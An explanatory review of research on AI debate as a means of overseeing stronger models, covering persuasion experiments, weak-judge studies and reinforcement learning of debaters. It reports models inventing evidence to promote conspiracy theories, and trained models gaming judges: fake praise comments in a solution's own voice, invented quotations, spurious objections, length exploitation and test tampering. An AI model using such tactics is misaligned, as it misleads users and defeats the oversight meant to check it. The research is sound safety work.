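In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed their theory with an AI that argued for or against it. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of these theories as false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted five to ten minutes.

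| AI model | Instruction about evidence | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | May invent evidence | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o | May invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | Must be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent evidence | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent evidence | 16.1 | 25.3 |
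| Grok 4 | May invent evidence | 20.9 | 18.5 |

When the models were free to invent evidence, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage, although it did produce very large shifts in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories and usually argued against them instead, so belief in them fell by 14 points even when the model was told to raise it.

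Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and barely affected its ability to argue against the theories. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all, sometimes because the accurate facts it gathered led it to the opposite conclusion. The instruction also weakened its case when it did argue for the theory.

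For debate, the more worrying result is that the rise in belief did not disappear. The model could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Outright lying was not especially effective. When promoting a theory, Claude made false claims 40.7% of the time and Gemini 88.6%, yet Claude raised belief more. A rule against false statements, or software that verifies quotations, would therefore still leave a dishonest debater considerable room to mislead judges.

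Results are similar for questions with definite answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to persuade someone taking a quiz. Claude was more persuasive for both right and wrong answers, so it raised quiz scores when it argued for right answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong answers.

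Newer models can out-argue experts too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for positions on British policy in text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a scale of 0 to 100. They also beat professional fundraisers at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

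The AI models' advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information they provide. The human debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers restricted the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than elite debaters who had practised against the AI. The restriction also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Because it made the models both briefer and slower, the experiment doesn't show how much each change mattered.

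The accuracy of claims mattered less than their number. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false (correlation 0.05). Most of the effect on opinions had faded at a follow-up five to ten months later, but this would help little in a debate, where the judge decides straight away.

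*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports that people learned which adviser to trust only if someone told them the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed a reliable adviser 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they followed the bad adviser at least as often as the good one. Debate is meant for questions on which nobody can give this feedback. Even people who had worked out that an adviser was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

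Doing one's own research may not be enough either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people GPT-4's answers to difficult questions on subjects such as law and surgery, and let them check the answers online. Afterwards, people were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In a preliminary experiment with an older model, people who saw a short argument for each of the two possible answers were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

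### What a reply could change

Irving and colleagues assume that lies are easy to refute, but not that they sound unconvincing. Debate could therefore work well even if people believe an unchallenged falsehood as readily as a truth. In that case, though, judges can't be expected to sense which side is lying, so the opponent has to provide nearly all of the protection against lies.

In Costello and colleagues' experiments, after one AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second AI gave something close to a reply by correcting the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant who was 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour became 99% sure after talking to the first AI, and 10% sure after the correction.

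This is encouraging, but the correction had advantages that an honest debater would not have. Participants had just read a notice that the first AI might have lied to them. The second AI had seen the first one's instructions, and the first one could not reply. In a debate, the judge hears two AI systems accuse each other of being wrong and is not told which to believe. The experiment suggests that people will give up a false belief when a source they have reason to trust corrects it, but debate needs a stronger result than that.

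An opponent could also cancel out the advantage of writing more, provided it can write as fast as the debater. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that even a champion human debater could not do this without a limit on the AI's speed and length. Word limits would remove the advantage in volume, but the opponent would still face Kovařík and Carey's problem of distracting evidence, which can take longer to answer than to present.

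An opponent may help most against misleading selections of true facts, because it can supply the missing context, as debater A did in the New York debate about "The Cool War". It is less clear whether an opponent could protect a judge from anchoring, fallacies or jargon. The opponent can point out the trick, but a dishonest debater can make the same accusation against an honest one. Nearly half of the judges in Liu and colleagues' unmanipulated debates thought they had noticed some bias, so judges might well believe a false accusation.

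## Experiments with AI judges weaker than the debaters

Training debaters on a judge's verdicts requires far more verdicts than people can give, and AI judges are fast and cheap, so training experiments such as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* let an AI model decide who won. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one debate about a programming problem cost about six cents and took five and a half minutes.

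A weak AI judge can also stand in for the people who may one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. It may be a poor stand-in, since debate made some of Carro and colleagues' AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. All the evidence comes from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar method in production.

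### Debate when nothing is hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate helps a judge who can see everything but reasons less well than the debaters. They used nine sets of two-choice questions. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

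Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task. To be useful, debate should also lead to more accurate verdicts than the judge reaches alone. It did so on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge, except with Gemma, the weakest judge. Giving the judge the article led to even more accurate verdicts than debate.

On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the result depended on which model was judging. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma did worse, perhaps because it was too weak to learn from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, also did worse. So much of debate's success in the story experiments probably came from giving the judge quotations it lacked. Another possible explanation, from Kenton and colleagues, is that judging a debate is unfamiliar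 to models because developers mostly train them to answer questions directly.

They also tested letting the AI argue for the answer it believes. Judges were about as likely to side with a consultant who had chosen the wrong answer as with one who had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. On questions with nothing hidden from the judge, overall accuracy was about the same with or without an opponent.

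### What judge accuracy leaves out

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight procedures. They imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which an AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would be just as accurate. But nobody would be supervising the model, which would earn the same reward for a wrong answer.

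They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth, which they call the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI argues for that one. These probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, and the AI does slightly better by being honest than by lying. Under OpenTrust both are 1, so the ASD is zero.

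When two copies of one model debate and speak at the same time, the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy is honest, so the ASD provides no information beyond judge accuracy. The ASD is useful for comparing debate with single-AI procedures such as consultancy.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models arguing. They used a version of the ASD that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored about 1.4 and consultancy about 0.3. But a judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, so rewarding the AI for agreeing with the judge's own opinion would have encouraged honesty almost as much as debate did.

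An AI that made one argument and took no questions scored 1.23, far above consultancy. The researchers suggest that judges become easier to manipulate when they talk with an adviser. The instructions may also have contributed to the difference, because the researchers told only the consultants that their arguments didn't have to be correct.

One limit of the ASD is that it uses models told to lie as stand-ins for models with bad aims. Another is that it is an average, so a procedure could score well even if a few disastrous lies still succeeded.

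### Judging one proposed solution

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, is the most detailed study of weak judges. Published in June 2026, it updates their May paper. In their version of debate, one copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem, and another copy, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Neither has to defend an assigned answer. After two rounds of speeches, the weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

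The experiments used 976 programming problems graded by hidden tests, more than 700 competition mathematics problems, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. On the puzzles, the debaters were far more capable than the judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of them alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On the programming problems, the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

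Most of the solutions were right, so a judge could look accurate by accepting everything. The researchers therefore measured the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "right" and one for "wrong". Each F1 score is 2c / (2c + e), where c is the number of times the judge gave that verdict correctly and e is the judge's total number of errors.

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts all of them is 75% accurate, with an F1 of 0.86 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", so the macro-F1 is 0.43. Another judge accepts 60 of the 75 right solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. This judge is also 75% accurate, but the F1 scores are 0.83 for "right" and 0.55 for "wrong", so the macro-F1 is 0.69.

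| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
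| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy for five of the eight pairs. The exceptions were gpt-oss on code and the smaller Qwen pair on both code and mathematics. The mathematics results are weaker evidence for debate, because the proposer's explanations made all three judges worse than reading the solution alone did. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 from the solution alone and 0.746 after a debate, so debate avoided the harm that consultancy did but didn't improve the judge's score.

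A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often. If half of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random scores 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random scores only 0.40. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect explained about 1 point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. They also reported that debate beat consultancy in plain accuracy by about 11 percentage points for both puzzle pairs, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 5.0 and 2.5 for the two mathematics pairs it helped.

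On puzzles and code, most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong solutions. In training, accepting a wrong solution is a more serious error than rejecting a right one, because it rewards bad reasoning instead of only withholding a reward. The Opus judge accepted a wrong solution in 27.7% of all cases after consultancy and in 18.5% after debate. But only about 40% of the solutions were wrong, so even after debate it accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

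### Verifying or deferring

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the results on code and puzzles to whether the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". For that, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge also has to test the critic's opinion as a claim, instead of summarising it as testimony.

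Both conditions held for the three pairs that debate helped, and neither held for the two that it didn't. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone isn't enough for debate to help. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from the effect of general ability.

The researchers had Claude Opus read and label the transcripts to find out how judges reached their verdicts. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 82% of the time after consultancy but only 31% of the time after debate. For the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% after consultancy to 53% after debate. The other three judges checked at least 88% of the time in both settings.

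In a problem about trees, a critic helped the Qwen judge find a useful test. The program receives a number of nodes, n, and a sum, and has to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to that sum. The proposer's program rejected only sums smaller than n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem and one trivial case, and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge wrote a new test with three nodes and a sum of 3, which is impossible. The program built a tree with a sum of 5, so the judge rejected the program.

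The gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a similar objection. Its critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge falsely replied that the program had a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers sorted the reasoning behind verdicts into four types:

- In verification, the judge does its own work, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample.
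- In a shortcut, it repeats what a debater said as if that were a check.
- In frame inheritance, it adopts the proposer's account of the problem and checks the solution against that account.
- In rationalisation, it constructs a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict.

When a judge accepted a wrong solution to a puzzle, frame inheritance occurred 89% to 100% of the time, meaning that the judge adopted the proposer's rule and confirmed that the solution followed it without testing whether the rule was right. On code, the gpt-oss and Qwen3-4B judges mostly took shortcuts when they accepted wrong solutions. When judges rejected right solutions, they usually rationalised, which suggests that they did the wrong work rather than too little. These percentages are uncertain because no person checked Claude's labels.

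Even judges who appear to verify may be relying heavily on the critic. On code, the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it gets right) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Their error counts also support this conclusion. The Qwen critic misjudged 10.7% of the programs and the judge misjudged 12.1% after a full debate, so the judge would have done slightly better by copying the critic. The two puzzle judges, though, did slightly better than their critics.

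Deferring to a better-informed critic is reasonable if the critic is honest. These critics had no assigned side and no instruction to deceive, and the commenter said the set-up sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. A judge that usually follows the critic would be easy to mislead if the critic aimed to get a bad solution accepted. The critic, proposer and judge also came from the same model family each time, so they may have shared blind spots.

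### How much depends on the judge and the instructions

When the researchers replaced the Qwen judge on code with the larger model that was debating, debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge did much better than the smaller one without a critic and about as well with one. Debate therefore seems to help most when the judge can test an objection but could not have found it alone. Kenton and colleagues' results without hidden articles fit this pattern, since debate did not help their weakest judge or the judge that matched the debaters.

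The judge's instructions also affected the results. The original prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and construct their own checks. Removing these instructions halved debate's lead over consultancy for the original Qwen judge, to 7.3 points, because the judge did better after consultancy. In one debate under the original prompt, the proposer and critic both correctly said a program worked, but the judge overruled them, citing a bug that would occur when an index was −1. The line just above ruled that case out. Telling a weak judge to be sceptical can apparently lead it to invent faults. But removing the instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because more of its verdicts became unreadable, so no one prompt suits every judge.

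Longer debates did not help. For the three code and puzzle pairs that benefited from debate, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time. With Gemini, a single critique cost about 13 cents per puzzle, compared with 49 cents for a full debate. Kenton and colleagues and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found no benefit from extra rounds. In the theory, replies matter because someone may be lying and the question may be too large to check at once. Neither was usually true in these experiments, so the results don't refute the theory.

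Some of the answer keys were also faulty. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept far more wrong programs after debate than after reading only the solution. An AI review then found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task specified a series covering a range of dates "inclusive", which would give ten entries for 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge accepted them, but the test marked them wrong.

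Debates about mathematics have a related problem. In one trial debate, the critic approved a correct final number without checking the step the proof depended on. The May paper gave this as a reason to leave out mathematics problems graded only by their final answers, but the June update included them.

### Advocates before an AI judge

AI judges behave differently when two advocates have to argue for opposite sides. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this on 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge had dissented in each appeal, so experts disagreed about the right outcome.

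Four AI models of varying skill wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty AI judges then each read the facts and one argument per side. Some of the judges were the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Because the researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, each advocate should have won about half the time if the judges had decided only on the merits.

The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, depending on the judge. The most persuasive model won between 63% and more than 90% of cases against the least persuasive. Some of this influence is desirable, because a judge should respond to a good legal point. In all eight comparisons of a model with itself, the copy that had seen a summary of the real lawyers' arguments won more often, so substance made some difference. But the effect was small, and most of the individual comparisons were not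 statistically significant.

A judge that seems hard to persuade may be unable to tell the arguments apart. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the judge least affected by the advocates' skill. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, 58% of its verdicts changed. It also abandoned its initial view 82% of the time when it read only an argument against that view. It probably seemed independent because its choices were close to random. Even the most consistent judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed 11% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

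An opponent may at least reduce the tendency of AI models to agree with whoever is talking to them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned its initial view in 11% of cases when it read an opposing argument afresh, but in 55% when a user made the same argument in reply to its decision. Suttle and Lillis suggest that hearing two sides largely removes this problem, since the model has no single user to please.

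### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the supervised system becomes more capable relative to its supervisor. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. They gave each model a rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill as a supervisor and as an opponent trying to defeat supervision.

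In debates on a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues consider this promising, because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters. But on one set of yes-or-no questions, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

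They then considered a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 73% of the time. They calculated the best achievable success rate from their fitted ratings, without running such chains. When the final system was rated 400 points above the first supervisor, the rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other tests, including one in which the supervisor had to find hidden malicious code. The rates generally fell as the gap widened.

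Debate's lead over the other tests means little, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a supervisor acting at random in the other tests would almost never succeed. At a gap of 400 points, debate was therefore barely better than guessing. The debaters also had not practiced against a particular judge.

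## What happens when debaters are trained to win

In most experiments so far, researchers told the debaters to win but did not train them on the results. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts it to make attempts like the highest-rewarded ones more common. Suppose one critique in 200 contains a phrase that happens to sway the judge. This would barely affect the results of an ordinary experiment, but in training the model gets a little extra reward each time it uses the phrase, so it uses it more and more, and the phrase may end up in every debate. The judge normally stays the same throughout training, so the phrase keeps working.

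Debate is meant to be used in training, which is also its hardest test. Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing the task properly. The damage may go beyond wrong answers. In a post about their training experiment, Google DeepMind researchers give the example of a coding agent that earns reward by tampering with the tests of its own code. If this happens often enough, the agent might learn more generally that the ends justify the means.

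### Fooling a judge without an opponent

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied a simpler form of the problem, without debate. Two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained to solve school word problems. Their reward was a judge's estimate of how likely each solution was to be right, and the judge did not know the correct answer. The table shows the smaller model's results on 200 problems not used in training.

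| Judge | Correct answers, before and after training | Answers the judge accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |

The wrong answers that judges accepted were mostly fluent and ordinary. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger model worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Even the best of the three judges accepted this answer.

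Wang also rewarded both models for correct answers, to check whether the training method could improve them at all. The larger model improved by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller one did not clearly improve, so its decline when trained to win can be attributed to the judges, but its failure to improve cannot.

To measure how badly a judge is fooled, Wang uses

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training and F is the share it accepts late in training. With the 3-billion judge, the share rose from about 27% to 86%, so h was about 0.8. It was 0.98 for the smallest judge in the table and 0.37 for the largest. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start ended up less badly fooled (rank correlation −0.69). Size alone was a poor guide, since h ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 among judges of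 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers.

How quickly hacking sets in is less clear. In a comparison that Wang specified in advance, the judge with the larger capability lead over the model it supervised was hacked 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what one might expect. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of this lead from that of the judge's own quality. In all but one pairing, the judge was at least as large as the model, which is the reverse of the situation debate is meant for.

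### The first gain from training debaters

An opponent might prevent this by pointing out the faulty sum. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, New York University, 2024) provided the first evidence that training debaters can help a judge. Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had tried this the year before but found no significant gain.

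A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters debated questions about stories hidden from the judge, GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers first trained the judge on human verdicts from the earlier story experiments, because before this training it sided with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

They then trained the debater on debates against itself. At each of its turns, it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued from both. Each speech's score was the judge's confidence in the debater's side at the end of the resulting debate. Training made the model more likely to write speeches like the higher-scoring one, without telling it which answers were right.

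The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training. The judge was four percentage points more accurate in debates between two copies of the trained debater than in debates between two copies of the earlier version. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but the judge did not become more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant seemed to quote less. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quotations repeated ones from its first. The researchers also tried a second judge, GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. The debaters that did best with the first judge also did best with GPT-4o (correlation 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so they had probably learned what worked on one particular judge.

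However, rebuttals hardly affected the judges' accuracy. Averaged over training, judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Verdicts were equally accurate after debates with a single round of speeches, in which nobody could reply. The opponent helped mainly by supplying the other side's evidence, whereas the original idea was that debate works because lies are easy to refute. The debaters were also much weaker than the judge in everything except access to the story, so they may not have been good enough to find the judge's weaknesses.

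### Training before a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by a Google DeepMind team in August 2026, reports a test with a judge that really was less capable than the debaters. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI model supplies the reward.

The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The larger model solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

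One copy of the larger model, called Alice, writes a solution, and another copy, called Bob, reads it and writes a critique. Both can reason privately before writing. The judge reads the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. Alice and Bob are the same model with different instructions, so the rewards from both roles train that one model.

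For comparison, the team also trained Alice without Bob and ran one version in which an answer key replaced the judge. In the main runs with the judge, the team used the correct answers only to measure what was happening.

To track the judge's reliability, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge who accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the 30 wrong ones has an MCC of about 0.69. If training leads the judge to accept 68 of the right answers and 24 of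 the wrong ones, Alice's average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.92, but the MCC falls to about 0.29.

Something like this happened when Alice trained without a critic. Her reward kept rising, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and her accuracy rose and then declined. With Bob in the debate, the reward rose less, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off at its peak.

| Source of reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
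|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The team reports that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The gap was 4.7 points, and debate gained 2.1 of them.

This percentage is sensitive to small changes in the answer-key figure, which comes from a single run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. The team estimates a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but admits this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

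Debate's stability matters more than the two-point difference. Debate training took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of it went into solving problems, but training past that point did no obvious harm. A developer with an answer key could stop critic-free training at its peak and lose little. But nobody has an answer key for the questions debate is meant for, so a developer would probably continue critic-free training for too long without noticing.

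### What Alice and Bob learned

Without a critic, Alice learned to write the judge's opinion for it. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters, in order, to the top of a secretary's pile over a day. The secretary types whichever letter is on top, and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The question is how many typing orders are possible for the rest of the day. Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and be typed next. That left only the choice of which of the first seven letters remained, so she answered 2⁷, or 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type other letters before it arrives.

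After her solution, Alice added comments in the voices of the other participants, such as "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no Bob in this version. The judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer. Such comments appeared in about 90% of Alice's solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

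When Alice trained against Bob, she did not develop these habits, although she still took mathematical shortcuts. Some of Bob's critiques were very good. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, and her answer was valid only if a certain cubic equation had three positive roots. She checked only a condition that makes three real roots possible but doesn't guarantee them. In fewer than 100 words, Bob pointed out that the equation has only one real root at her supposed minimum, and the judge ruled against her.

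Bob also learned to quibble over wording, such as by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This occasionally won him a vote or two but rarely a majority. He often conceded that Alice was right early in training but hardly ever did later. He behaved the same way whether his instructions told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to argue against every solution, because the reward was the same.

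Rewards even overrode an instruction to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. Alice followed it at first, sometimes giving herself away with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training she learned to ignore the instruction and solved problems about as well as usual, with or without Bob. This is encouraging, but as the DeepMind team says, it is a fairly mild test. An instruction to deceive is probably much easier to train away than a habit of deception that a model learned in training.

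### Short critiques and what they cost

These results depend on a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques kept getting longer, he won almost every debate because the judge favoured length, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The DeepMind team therefore penalised critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits protected Alice's accuracy about equally well, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate. The team concludes that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge's flaws unless something restricts them.

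The 100-word limit may not leave Bob room to explain a subtle error. A hundred words are enough to say that an equation has one root instead of three, but they might not be enough to show why a long argument fails. The limit makes up for one known weakness in judges, that length influences them, but it offers no obvious protection against others.

Bob has a further advantage because he writes his critique after reading the solution, while Alice has to prepare for any critique he might write. The DeepMind researchers are not very worried about this. They plan to keep only Alice's first answer once training is over, and they compare Bob to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, Bob may even lie if the pressure improves Alice's solutions. They were less happy that, in the transcripts, Bob used bold type and capital letters and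 demanded that the judge rule against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

A weaker judge makes the problem worse. When the team switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to invent quotations and to claim falsely that Alice had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy substantially, nearly to the level she had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply had made no difference. An extra round may therefore be worthwhile only when the judge can't recognize the critic's false claims without help. Alice used her reply to accuse Bob in capital letters, so the improvement did not come from more civil debate.

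### Better answers from worse verdicts

The DeepMind team contrasts its results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained one model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions before a weaker judge. Their model's solutions became more accurate, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. It condemned correct solutions so harshly that the judge rejected more and more of them. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call a solution correct in the first and denounce it in the debate's last speech, when nobody could reply.

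Bad verdicts can still produce good solutions because training responds to differences in reward, so the judge only has to reward right solutions somewhat more than wrong ones on average. If a judge pressured into rejecting most solutions accepts 20% of right ones and 5% of wrong ones, a right solution still receives four times as much reward on average.

This makes the two results easier to reconcile, but it also limits what either shows about checking a verdict. A judge who rejects 80% of correct solutions is little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular solution is correct. Judge hacking by the critic may be tolerable if a developer wants only a better problem-solver, but the verdicts need to be accurate if the developer also wants to use debates to check the finished model's work.

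The critic may have taken over in one experiment and not the other because the models differed in how many of their problems they could already solve. The DeepMind team points out that the other group's model had already mastered most of its problems, which is probably why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). When most solutions are right, a critic has few real mistakes to find and can often win only by inventing some.

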